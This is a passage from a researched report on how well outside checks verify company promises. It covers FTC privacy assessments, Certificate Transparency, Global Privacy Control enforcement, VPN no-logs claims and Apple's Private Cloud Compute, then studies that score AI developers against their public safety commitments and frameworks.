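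For example, an assessor can confirm that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor would try to create an account with a weak password and see whether the system rejected it.

Google was assessed on seven points, including whether it had a written privacy programme, employees who worked on it, and procedures for identifying and dealing with risks. The assessor confirmed, for example, that Google had a public privacy policy and trained some of its employees. The redacted 2012 report was 22 pages long and covered all of Google's products. It also covered the period of the Safari cookies, but the public version did not mention them.

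According to Gray, the public versions of the Google and Facebook assessments do not appear to map where personal data went, inside or outside the company. They also do not appear to list the promises each company made outside its official policy or check whether it kept them. Google's misleading statement about Safari was on a help page, so an assessor who compared only its main policy with its conduct could have missed it.

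Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments* reprints the abstract of a 2016 article by law professor Chris Hoofnagle that makes a similar criticism. Hoofnagle examined reports on Google and TRENDnet, a maker of internet-connected cameras, and concluded that policymakers wrongly believed the assessments were as rigorous as formal audits. The mistake also affected other countries, because their regulators relied on the FTC's supervision of American companies.

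### The Facebook assessments

The best-known assessment is the accounting firm PwC's, completed for Facebook in 2017. It concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information, according to the Associated Press' *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018). The assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, in late 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had sold users' data to Cambridge Analytica, Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reported.

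The app collected most of the data in 2014, before this period began, so the preceding assessment presumably covered the collection. But Facebook discovered the sale during the period PwC was assessing, and the sale affected as many as 87 million users. An assessor judging whether Facebook could prevent unauthorised disclosure would have had good reason to examine it. PwC's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the FTC's later allegations about Facebook's privacy programme.

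PwC's opinion may have been correct on its own terms. Facebook's managers may not have chosen a control for detecting what developers did with data after receiving it, in which case every control they did choose could have worked. The public cannot tell whether this happened, because the FTC published only redacted versions of the reports. EPIC (2018) requested the 2013, 2015 and 2017 assessments under freedom of information law in March 2018, and the FTC (2019) told a court that it had consulted both Facebook and PwC about what to withhold.

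A dispute over phone makers shows another limit of relying on managers' claims. For a decade, some makers could retrieve personal information about Facebook users' friends, including friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook argued these companies were "service providers" to which the order allowed it to give data. An accounting firm might not try to judge whether that legal argument was right. In the Google assessment, the assessor expressly declined responsibility for how Google interpreted privacy law or whether it complied.

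### The reviewer's conflict of interest

A reviewer who depends on a company for fees has a reason not to upset it. Suppose a certifier has 1,000 clients that each pay $5,000 a year. A quick check costs $200 per client and finds nothing wrong. A thorough inspection costs $3,000 per client and leads the certifier to expel 50 of them. The certifier keeps $4.8 million with the quick check but only $1.75 million with the thorough inspection. Lost fees account for $250,000 of the difference, and the rest is the added cost of inspection. A certifier can therefore do a poor job simply by not looking hard, without knowingly approving a bad client.

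BBBOnline's members also paid for their seals, but its example suggests that this conflict of interest can be managed. The Better Business Bureaus had a broader reputation to protect and could reject applicants using complaint records they already had. However, many more companies chose TRUSTe. When companies can choose their reviewer, a strict one may stay honest but lose most of the business to its competitors.

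The FTC's assessors can argue that they did what the orders asked. The orders called for procedures "generally accepted" in the profession, and Gray concedes that this wording let an assessor use either a detailed set of published privacy principles or a company's own list. She also acknowledges that a basic programme might suit a small start-up. The reviews may have been useful even when they missed scandals, because a company that expects an assessor has to put someone in charge of privacy and document that person's work. Critics who read only redacted reports may also underestimate the testing behind them.

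A weak review can do harm, though, if regulators treat it as proof. When the FTC acted against the identity-protection company LifeLock in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. In its 2017 case against Upromise, by contrast, the FTC alleged that the company's assessments were too narrow.

The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook changed the terms of the company's privacy assessments. The agency could now approve and remove the assessor, who had to gather evidence independently and could not rely primarily on what managers said. Facebook still paid for the assessments, but when the FTC accused it of new violations in 2023, the agency said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. One case cannot prove that the new terms led the assessor to report problems,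 since the programme and the assessor had also changed.

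## Privacy claims that outsiders could check for themselves

Seal programmes and FTC assessors relied heavily on what a company told or chose to show them. In a few areas of privacy and security, outsiders could run the check themselves. These cases help test the idea that checking works where outsiders can repeat it and someone can impose consequences for a failure.

### Certificate Transparency

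A browser that opens a secure connection to a bank must verify that the server belongs to the bank. A certificate authority vouches for this by issuing the bank a digital certificate, and it promises to check first that the applicant controls the web address. If any one of the hundreds of authorities issues a certificate for the bank's address to a stranger, the stranger may be able to impersonate the bank and read what its customers send.

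The Certificate Transparency system makes these certificates public. Authorities submit them to logs, which are public lists that operators may add to but not alter. Each log's operator returns a signed, timestamped promise to publish the certificate by a deadline. According to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), Chrome and Safari, which together have over 90% of the browser market, accept a certificate only if it is in more than one log. An authority could still issue a certificate secretly, but most browsers would reject it.

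The logs use a Merkle tree. The operator turns each certificate into a short fingerprint, called a hash, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, is left. The operator signs each new root and must be able to show that the new tree contains the old one unchanged, which it cannot do if it has deleted or edited an entry. To prove that a certificate is in the log, it supplies one fingerprint per round of pairing, which means three for a log of eight certificates and about 30 for a log of a billion.

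An operator that tampers with a log can therefore leave proof of its own misconduct. Proving that a certificate was wrongly issued is harder. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) explains that the people who monitor logs can find suspicious certificates but cannot conclusively prove misconduct. Often only the owner of an address knows which certificates it ordered.

The logs helped expose twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued for the address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina did not have permission from the internet company Cloudflare, which operates the address. People use 1.1.1.1 to look up the locations of websites, so someone using the certificates to impersonate Cloudflare could have learned which sites they visited. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that outsiders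 alerted the company through its vulnerability programme and a Certificate Transparency mailing list. Cloudflare had no evidence that anyone had abused the certificates.

Nobody alerted Cloudflare for about a year and a half, even though the evidence was public. Red Hot Cyber reports that Cloudflare partly blamed itself, because it had not checked the logs properly and its alert system did not cover this kind of certificate. Smaller organisations have even less capacity to monitor the logs. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) notes that a domain owner who wants to spot a bad certificate quickly must download whole logs continuously, so many owners pay or trust someone else to do it.

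Browser makers can punish an authority by refusing to accept its certificates. In May 2025 Google announced that, from about August 1, Chrome would stop trusting new certificates issued by Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Existing certificates kept working, which spared the authorities' customers. Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* describes how Chrome can enforce such a cut-off using the logs' timestamps, so an authority would gain nothing by backdating a certificate.

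Chrome and Mozilla had already imposed a similar penalty on a larger authority, Entrust, for certificates issued after November 2024. Cloudflare reported that Entrust then arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another authority, so the penalty did not force it out of the business. Google's stated reasons in 2025 concern authorities' general conduct and their responses to incidents, and do not establish that the logs exposed the failures.

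Certificate Transparency is informative even though it is a security scheme and an authority's promise to check applicants is not about personal data. A certificate authority is in much the same position as a privacy seal company. Many authorities charge the websites they vouch for, so they too have a reason not to be strict. But outsiders can inspect the certificates an authority issues, and the browser makers that can punish it do not depend on its fees. The main limit on the comparison is that a certificate is a distinct object that can go on a public list, while copying a customer file from one server to another creates no such object.

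### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that signals to every website a person visits not to sell or share their data. The browser adds a short line, "Sec-GPC: 1", to each request for a page and makes the setting available to programs running on the page. Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, point out that GPC has an advantage over consent banners because its signal arrives with the first request, whereas a banner may load after the advertising trackers have started.

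Do Not Track, an earlier signal that worked in almost the same way, failed. It dates from 2009, and every major browser adopted it, according to *SoK*. California required websites to disclose how they responded to it, but not to obey it. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, blame the lack of enforcement for the failure of both Do Not Track and the earlier machine-readable P3P policies.

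California's privacy rules require businesses that sell or share personal information to treat a GPC signal as a valid request to opt out, according to *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The law covers companies with at least $25 million in annual revenue, and smaller ones that trade heavily in Californians' data. Because obeying the signal is a legal duty, compliance cannot show how companies treat purely voluntary promises, but it can show what a repeatable check achieves.

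#### Measured compliance

Researchers test a website by visiting it with the GPC signal switched on and reading the codes it gives to advertisers. One common code has four characters, and the third shows whether the visitor has opted out. A site that obeys GPC should change "1YNN" (not opted out) to "1YYN" (opted out). Anyone with the right browser extension can repeat the test.

Compliance rose sharply after California strengthened its law. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) studied about 25,000 popular websites and found that 235 honoured the signal in November 2022 and 715 in January 2023, the month the changes took effect. By November 2023 the number had reached 814. However, the new law also let companies that obeyed the signal remove the opt-out links from their homepages. Most sites that removed their links offered no way to opt out at all.

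Since then, progress has been slow. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11,708 sites three times and found full compliance at 44% of the relevant sites in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% that April. An earlier study it cites had found only 12% in August 2022. These percentages leave out about two-thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data, whose compliance rate is unknown because they used none of the codes that the researchers could read.

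*One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) found similar rates on a different set of sites in August 2025. Of 1,310 sites using the older four-character code, 610 (46.6%) changed it correctly. The rate for a newer code was 47.2%, up from the 15% that an earlier study found in April 2024.

Changing the code has an effect only if advertisers receive it and act on it. Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7% of the advertisers in their data never received either code on a normal visit. They also counted tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit to another company. Depending on how they opted out, 57% to 64% of sites loaded fewer pixels afterwards, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them altogether.

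A tracker that remains after an opt-out does not prove a violation. The law lets a website keep sending data to a "service provider" whose contract forbids it to use the data for its own purposes, and outsiders cannot read those contracts. This helps explain the dispute over a March 2026 audit by the privacy company webXray, which found that 55% of the sites it checked set advertising cookies after an opt-out. The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked* reports that, according to the audit, Google ignored opt-out requests 86% of the time. 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that all three companies disputed the findings. California law does not restrict cookies as such, so a count of cookies probably overstates the number of violations.

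#### Penalties

California's first GPC penalty was a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in August 2022. Sephora had also missed a 30-day period in which it could have fixed the problem without penalty (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026). Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026. According to Mondaq's *$2.75 Million Record Settlement With Disney and California DOJ*, Disney had honoured the signal only on the device that sent it, even when the user was logged in to an account that covered several devices.

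Enforcement sped up in November 2026. CalPrivacy fined FedEx $2.975 million, the car rental company Hertz $1.55 million and the vehicle maker Polaris $910,986, all partly for failing to honour opt-out signals. The FedEx case also involved the kind of false statement that the FTC pursues. CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) alleges that FedEx said it did not sell or share personal information even though it took part in targeted advertising.

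The regulator CalPrivacy tested Polaris's website in a way that any visitor could have. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) describes how the regulator clicked "Decline All" and watched a Meta tracking pixel send personal information at that moment. CalPrivacy counted at least five violations for each affected visit, because some trackers passed the visitor's data on to other companies. Polaris must now scan its trackers every quarter for three years, and an officer or director must certify compliance every year. Polaris did not admit liability.

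The chance of a penalty still seems low. In August 2025, 700 of the 1,310 sites with the older code failed Aziz and Wilson's test. By late November 2026, California had penalised at least eight companies over opt-out signals: Sephora, Healthline, Tractor Supply, Disney, PlayOn, FedEx, Polaris and Hertz. Even if all eight had been among the 700, only about 1% of the failing sites would have led to a penalty in four years. The fines are also modest for companies as large as Disney and FedEx.

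Six of those eight penalties came after the August 2025 test, so it is too early to know whether they will raise compliance. The orders may raise it more than the fines do. CalPrivacy barred the clothing retailer Filson from selling or sharing data collected through visitors' devices until it can certify that it meets a list of requirements (CalPrivacy, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). From January 2027, browsers in California must offer an opt-out signal, so many more people will send one. In December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed requiring websites to honour the signal before they load any trackers used to sell or share data.

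### VPN providers that promise to keep no logs

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a customer's internet traffic through the provider's server. This hides the traffic from the customer's internet company, but the VPN provider could record it instead. Many providers promise to keep no logs of what their customers do. *Client-side Vulnerabilities in Commercial VPNs* (2019) describes this promise as a response to the problem of trust. The promise does not solve the problem, because customers cannot see what the provider's server records.

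Some VPN providers pay auditors to examine their systems. VPN Testing's *VPN “No-Logs” Policies Tested in Court* points out that the provider chooses the auditor, sets the scope and cooperates throughout, much like a company buying a privacy seal. The provider also knows when the auditor is coming. Police and courts also test the no-logs promise, but they want the logs to exist and can seize equipment or punish a provider that lies.

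Several providers have passed such tests. Turkish police seized an ExpressVPN server in 2017 while investigating the assassination of the Russian ambassador, and found no user data. Private Internet Access had its no-logging claim examined in court in 2016, 2018 and 2020 and showed each time that it had collected nothing, according to Tom's Guide's *Why Windscribe's court case proves how important VPN no-logging policies are*. Swedish police searched Mullvad's offices for customer data in 2023, but the data did not exist.

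Film companies asked a court to make the Swedish provider OVPN identify a customer. *OVPN wins court order*, which Wibergh wrote on the company's behalf, reports that OVPN won and that the film companies' experts could not prove that its systems might be storing logs. But according to ProPrivacy, OVPN told the court that it could in theory look up who was renting one of its dedicated addresses at that moment, though not who had rented it in the past. Its "no logs" claim therefore did not rule out identifying a current customer.

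Other claims failed. PureVPN had advertised that it kept no logs that could identify a user, but an FBI affidavit in a 2017 stalking case described how the company's records had helped connect the suspect to its service. IPVanish made a similar promise, but court papers that became widely known in 2018 showed that it had given American investigators a customer's connection details in 2016.

These examples cannot provide a base rate. A provider that passes a test has good reason to advertise it, but one that hands over logs is unlikely to say so, and investigators may not mention it either. Each test also covers only one customer or server at one time, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

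Finding no user data on a VPN company's server doesn't prove that the company keeps no logs. Dutch authorities seized a server from the Canadian provider Windscribe in February 2026. Windscribe's *No identifying logs* describes it as running entirely in memory, with no hard drive and no user data. Such a server loses its contents when someone unplugs it, which protects customers if police take it. TechRadar's *Dutch authorities seized one of Windscribe VPN's servers* argues that such a server cannot store logs even if the company changes its policy. But the company could still program the server to send logs to another machine, and an investigator who seized only the first server might never know.

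A company that breaks the promise mainly risks losing customers, if they find out. Keeping it can also lead to legal trouble. Greek authorities traced an attack to a Windscribe server and prosecuted the company's founder, Yegor Sak, because an unknown customer had used the service. Schneier on Security's *Windscribe Acquitted on Charges of Not Collecting Users’ Data* describes a two-year legal battle, which ended when a court dismissed the case in April 2025.

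Verification may have little to do with why so many claims held. A VPN provider earns its money from subscriptions and sells privacy as its main product, so it has less to gain from keeping records than an advertising company does. Storing records also costs money and leads to more police requests.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to let outsiders check what happens on its servers, whereas VPN customers cannot check what happens on their provider's. The service runs AI tasks that an iPhone or Mac cannot handle alone, such as summarising an email. Apple promises to use the data only to answer the request, never to store them, and to make these claims verifiable.

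Apple publishes the software images its servers run, and researchers can run the same images on their own machines. It also lists each release in an append-only log, like those used for certificates. When a phone contacts a server, the server's hardware computes and signs a fingerprint of the software the server has loaded, a process called attestation. The phone checks the signature and confirms that the release is in the log before it sends the key that decrypts the request. A server running unlisted software never gets the key, so it cannot read the data. If Apple wanted to start saving requests, it would have to publish the software that did so or defeat the hardware.

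In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart the software on Apple devices to see whether it followed this procedure. They confirmed that the devices used the published protocol. They also found no sign that earlier requests affected later answers, which might have happened if the servers had stored those requests.

They did find differences between Apple's documents and how its servers behaved. Each request carries one token to show that the device may use the service and another that should work only once. The servers accepted the same one-time token between two and five times. They also accepted requests that combined tokens from two different Macs, although Apple's documentation said the servers checked that the tokens matched. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code.

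Most of these faults weaken Apple's defences against people who abuse the service, not its users' privacy. One finding concerns privacy, because an extra value stored with the tokens could reveal which requests came from the same device. Only the server processing a request receives all the information needed to link it to others, so users depend on that server's software to discard that information. The researchers found the server faults by sending altered tokens to the live service, and attestation alone would not have revealed them.

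*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that attestation identifies the exact program on a server but not everything the program does. Someone still has to study the program, and Apple makes this difficult. It has released only part of the source code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the published images from that code to confirm that the two match. They also cannot inspect the hardware in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced that the service would also run on Google's cloud, with security hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. This adds independent sources of attestation but also more companies whose hardware and software users must trust.

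The phone automatically penalizes unlisted software by not sending it a key, but there is no automatic penalty if listed software breaks Apple's promise. A researcher would then have to find and publish the problem, and customers or regulators would have to respond.

### What the successful checks had in common

The evidence only partly supports the idea that checking works when outsiders can repeat the check and somebody can penalize failures. Certificate Transparency meets both conditions and has the best record. GPC also meets them, yet more than half of the sites tested failed. The most likely reason is that penalties are less certain for GPC. California has to build a case against one company at a time, whereas a browser maker can shut a certificate authority out of most browsers without going to court.

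The better checks also produced evidence without the company's cooperation. Most browsers reject a certificate that is missing from the logs, and a website cannot make a visitor's browser contact a tracker without leaving a trace there. The promises were also exact enough for a tester to recognise a failure.

Finally, a claim that outsiders can check still needs someone to check it. Fina's certificates were in public logs for months before anyone told Cloudflare, and only a few specialists can reverse-engineer Apple's software. A company may behave better because it knows outsiders could catch it, but that effect will fade if outsiders rarely catch anything.

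The table ranks the four schemes by how much an outsider can establish about the promise itself. GPC ranks above Private Cloud Compute because an ordinary visitor can see many of its failures directly, though Apple's design protects better against secret software changes.

| Rank and scheme | Promise or duty | What an outsider can establish | What checks caught | Penalty | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
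| 1. Certificate Transparency | Issue certificates only to those who control an address | Which logged certificates an authority has issued | Twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 | Browsers stop trusting the authority's new certificates | Owners may not watch the logs |
| 2. Global Privacy Control | Stop selling or sharing data after an opt-out | Whether a site passes on the opt-out and still loads trackers | Failures at more than half of the sites tested in 2025 | Fines up to $2.975 million, and orders to test or stop | Private contracts and what advertisers do with data |
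| 3. Private Cloud Compute | Use data only to answer a request, and never store them | Which software a phone will trust with its data | Token checks that differed from Apple's documents | Phone withholds data from unlisted software | Incomplete source code, and hardware that outsiders cannot inspect |
| 4. VPN "no-logs" claims | Keep no record of customers' activity | Very little, unless police or a court happen to test the claim | Records at PureVPN and IPVanish | Mainly lost customers | Other servers, other times and cases that nobody publicises |

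## Studies scoring AI companies against their safety promises

Researchers who want to know whether AI companies keep their safety promises have relied mostly on what the companies publish. Outsiders can't observe a company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, the way they can observe a website ignoring an opt-out. The researchers' scores measure up to four different things, which news reports often conflate.

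Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for hacking ability and to hold back any model that crosses a threshold. A researcher could ask whether the developer has published a framework containing this promise, whether the framework is any good, whether the developer followed it, and whether an outsider could tell. A developer might ignore an excellent framework or faithfully follow a poor one. It might also keep its promise in full and still score zero because it published no evidence.

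### The White House promises

In the most systematic study, Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They drew 30 indicators from the wording of the eight commitments and gave each company one point or none for each indicator. They used only documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let companies control their scores through what they chose to publish.

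This produced 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision separately and recorded a supporting quotation. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the others. That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because companies earned a little over half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

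The White House text has companies "commit generally to empowering" trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of a company's products, but it doesn't explain what that involves. Wang and colleagues therefore set their own test for the indicator "Empower trust and safety teams". They awarded the point if a company identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. They had made trust and safety assessments part of the process before a launch and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

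Adobe failed because it described an AI ethics engineering team but not that team's powers. Anthropic had called safety work a key goal of the whole company, but it also failed because the researchers found no evidence that it had empowered a particular team. Anthropic may still have given its safety staff more authority than Inflection did, since the score shows only that Inflection described its arrangements in public.

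#### Scores by company

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. These six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. The highest score among the other ten was IBM's 53.3%, which was also the average for all 16 companies. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

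Companies earned points for Forum membership on two indicators about sharing information. Without those indicators, the gap between members and non-members narrows only from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so the points for membership do not fully explain it. The commitments also suited members better, since a promise to protect model weights has little relevance to a company that builds few models of its own.

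#### Scores by commitment

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Report capabilities, limits and risks publicly | 7 | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test systems with insiders and outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Let outsiders report vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
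| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues report two different average scores for protecting model weights, both lower than the average for any other commitment. The averages differ because Palantir scores zero in the paper's text but gets full marks in its tables.

The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave these companies the full four points for marking such content. A company of this kind that had published nothing would have scored 13.3% overall, the same as Apple. But the eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9% for marking content, still the best result for any commitment. Many of them had adopted a common industry standard for labelling content.

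The weighting matters less. Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting is worth seven points and vulnerability reports are worth two. Giving all eight commitments equal weight would lower the average company score from 53% to 49% and put Microsoft ahead of Google.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their adversarial testing had covered all the risks listed in the commitments, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Companies seem to have kept the promises that served their commercial interests. But they also have more reason to publicise flattering work, so a score based on their own documents would show some of this pattern even if they had kept every promise equally well.

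#### What a point means

A company can score zero without breaking its commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. In the main text, eleven companies scored zero for protecting weights, but some of them may have protected their weights well. They resemble the companies that never disclosed whether they had met their emissions targets.

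By contrast, a company that publishes no report has failed to keep its commitment to public reporting. The average score of 64% on that commitment is therefore the closest the study comes to measuring how often companies keep their promises. Even this figure is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, which the July 2023 promises may not have covered.

A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps. They also couldn't tell which steps companies would have taken without the commitments.

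Companies have generally judged themselves more kindly. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information, but Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that it had shared more than what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards programme for people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

For an earlier *MIT Technology Review* article, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on adversarial testing and watermarking but less on information sharing, vulnerability reports and public reporting. The two assessments largely agree, even though one relied on the companies' answers and the other on published documents.

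### The frameworks promised at Seoul

Anyone could check whether the Seoul signatories had published their safety frameworks by the deadline, which was the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies had joined the original 16 by then.

In March 2025, the month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, included frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories (60%), ten of which were among the original 16. xAI's was only a draft. The other eight signatories were Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting those two as successes would raise the share to 70%.

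Companies that missed the deadline showed little sign of catching up. METR still counted twelve frameworks in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In mid-2026, about 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Between 30% and 40% of the signatories therefore seem to have broken a specific promise with a public deadline. This failure rate is more reliable than any in the White House study because it does not depend on companies' willingness to disclose their internal practices. But publishing a framework is far easier than halting a model, so the rate is weak evidence of how many companies would halt one. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published frameworks, and they also had the highest scores on the White House commitments.

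### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. The fourth edition of its Index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means readiness to control future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

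The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, research, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each expert could decide how much weight to give an indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

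This method allows for expert judgement, but it makes the grades hard to check. The institute keeps each panelist's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panel agreed that a company deserved a C or split between A and F. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released all 480 of their scores with a reason for each.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade and score |
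|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F (0.33) |

#### How good the frameworks are

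The safety frameworks domain uses criteria from SaferAI, another non-profit that rates these documents. The panel considered how a company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what safeguards it plans and who is responsible for decisions. Anthropic did best because its definitions and threat models were the most detailed and it provided for some outside review.

Thresholds were the most common weakness. Companies seldom expressed them as numbers, so outsiders could not tell what result would require stronger safeguards. In an article listed by METR, the Federation of American Scientists had already criticised frameworks for underspecified thresholds. The panel also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and reviewers called its thresholds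 "effectively non-binding".

Even these grades reflect more than the documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework but each received a D−, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which had published a framework, scored just one step higher.

#### The retreat from promises to pause

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors did. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

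This finding attracted the most attention and was the subject of WBUR's public-radio report *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026). The finding is that four companies diluted their commitments. It does not establish that any of them broke a promise then in force by continuing after crossing a danger level. xAI, the only other company in the Index with a framework, was not among the four, but it had arguably promised less in the first place.

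The overall grades barely reflect the retreat. All four companies scored higher than they had in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76 and Meta 1.06. Anthropic's score rose by 0.02 during a year when it dropped its commitment to pause. Small changes may mean little, because the institute has altered the indicators and the panel between editions. Still, an average over so many practices can hide the loss of the most important promise, so a stable grade is not evidence that a company's promises are stable.

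#### The scorers' own views

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. The institute's views also affect what the Index counts. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company that disagrees with the institute about policy could lose credit on the first indicator without having broken any promise.

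Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. It also described open models as a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors", what is safe for everyone. The objection to penalising open weights is reasonable for some of the indicators, since a company that releases its weights cannot control later uses in the same way. But it does not explain why Mistral had failed to publish the framework it promised at Seoul.

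The institute's leanings probably affect the grades more than they affect the facts it reports. A panel with a different outlook might have given Anthropic a B, but it would still have found that Mistral had no framework and that Anthropic had changed its policy.

### Whether companies followed their frameworks

The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came closer to alleging that companies had broken their promises, and the institute announced it under the title *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Its reviewers described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices. But their examples included missing independent oversight, thresholds that nobody could measure and unclear triggers for safeguards, most of which are weaknesses in the frameworks themselves. The reviewers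 also compared companies with emerging standards such as the European Union's code of practice, which may require more than a company has promised.

The 2026 edition reports that Anthropic and Meta had "substantially implemented" their frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs two years after the Seoul summit. But Anthropic's rating is based on its own answer to the survey. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

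Disclosing more can put a company at a disadvantage under these conditions. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It reported that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use within the company. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess such risks earlier. Its competitors may have done the same or worse without disclosing it. Companies that admitted missing their emissions targets faced a similar disadvantage.

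The panel had better evidence of companies' conduct on whistleblowing, because it could compare their policies with news reports. Reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not acted consistently with their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for example, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Wang and colleagues could not have found such a contradiction, because they excluded news reports.

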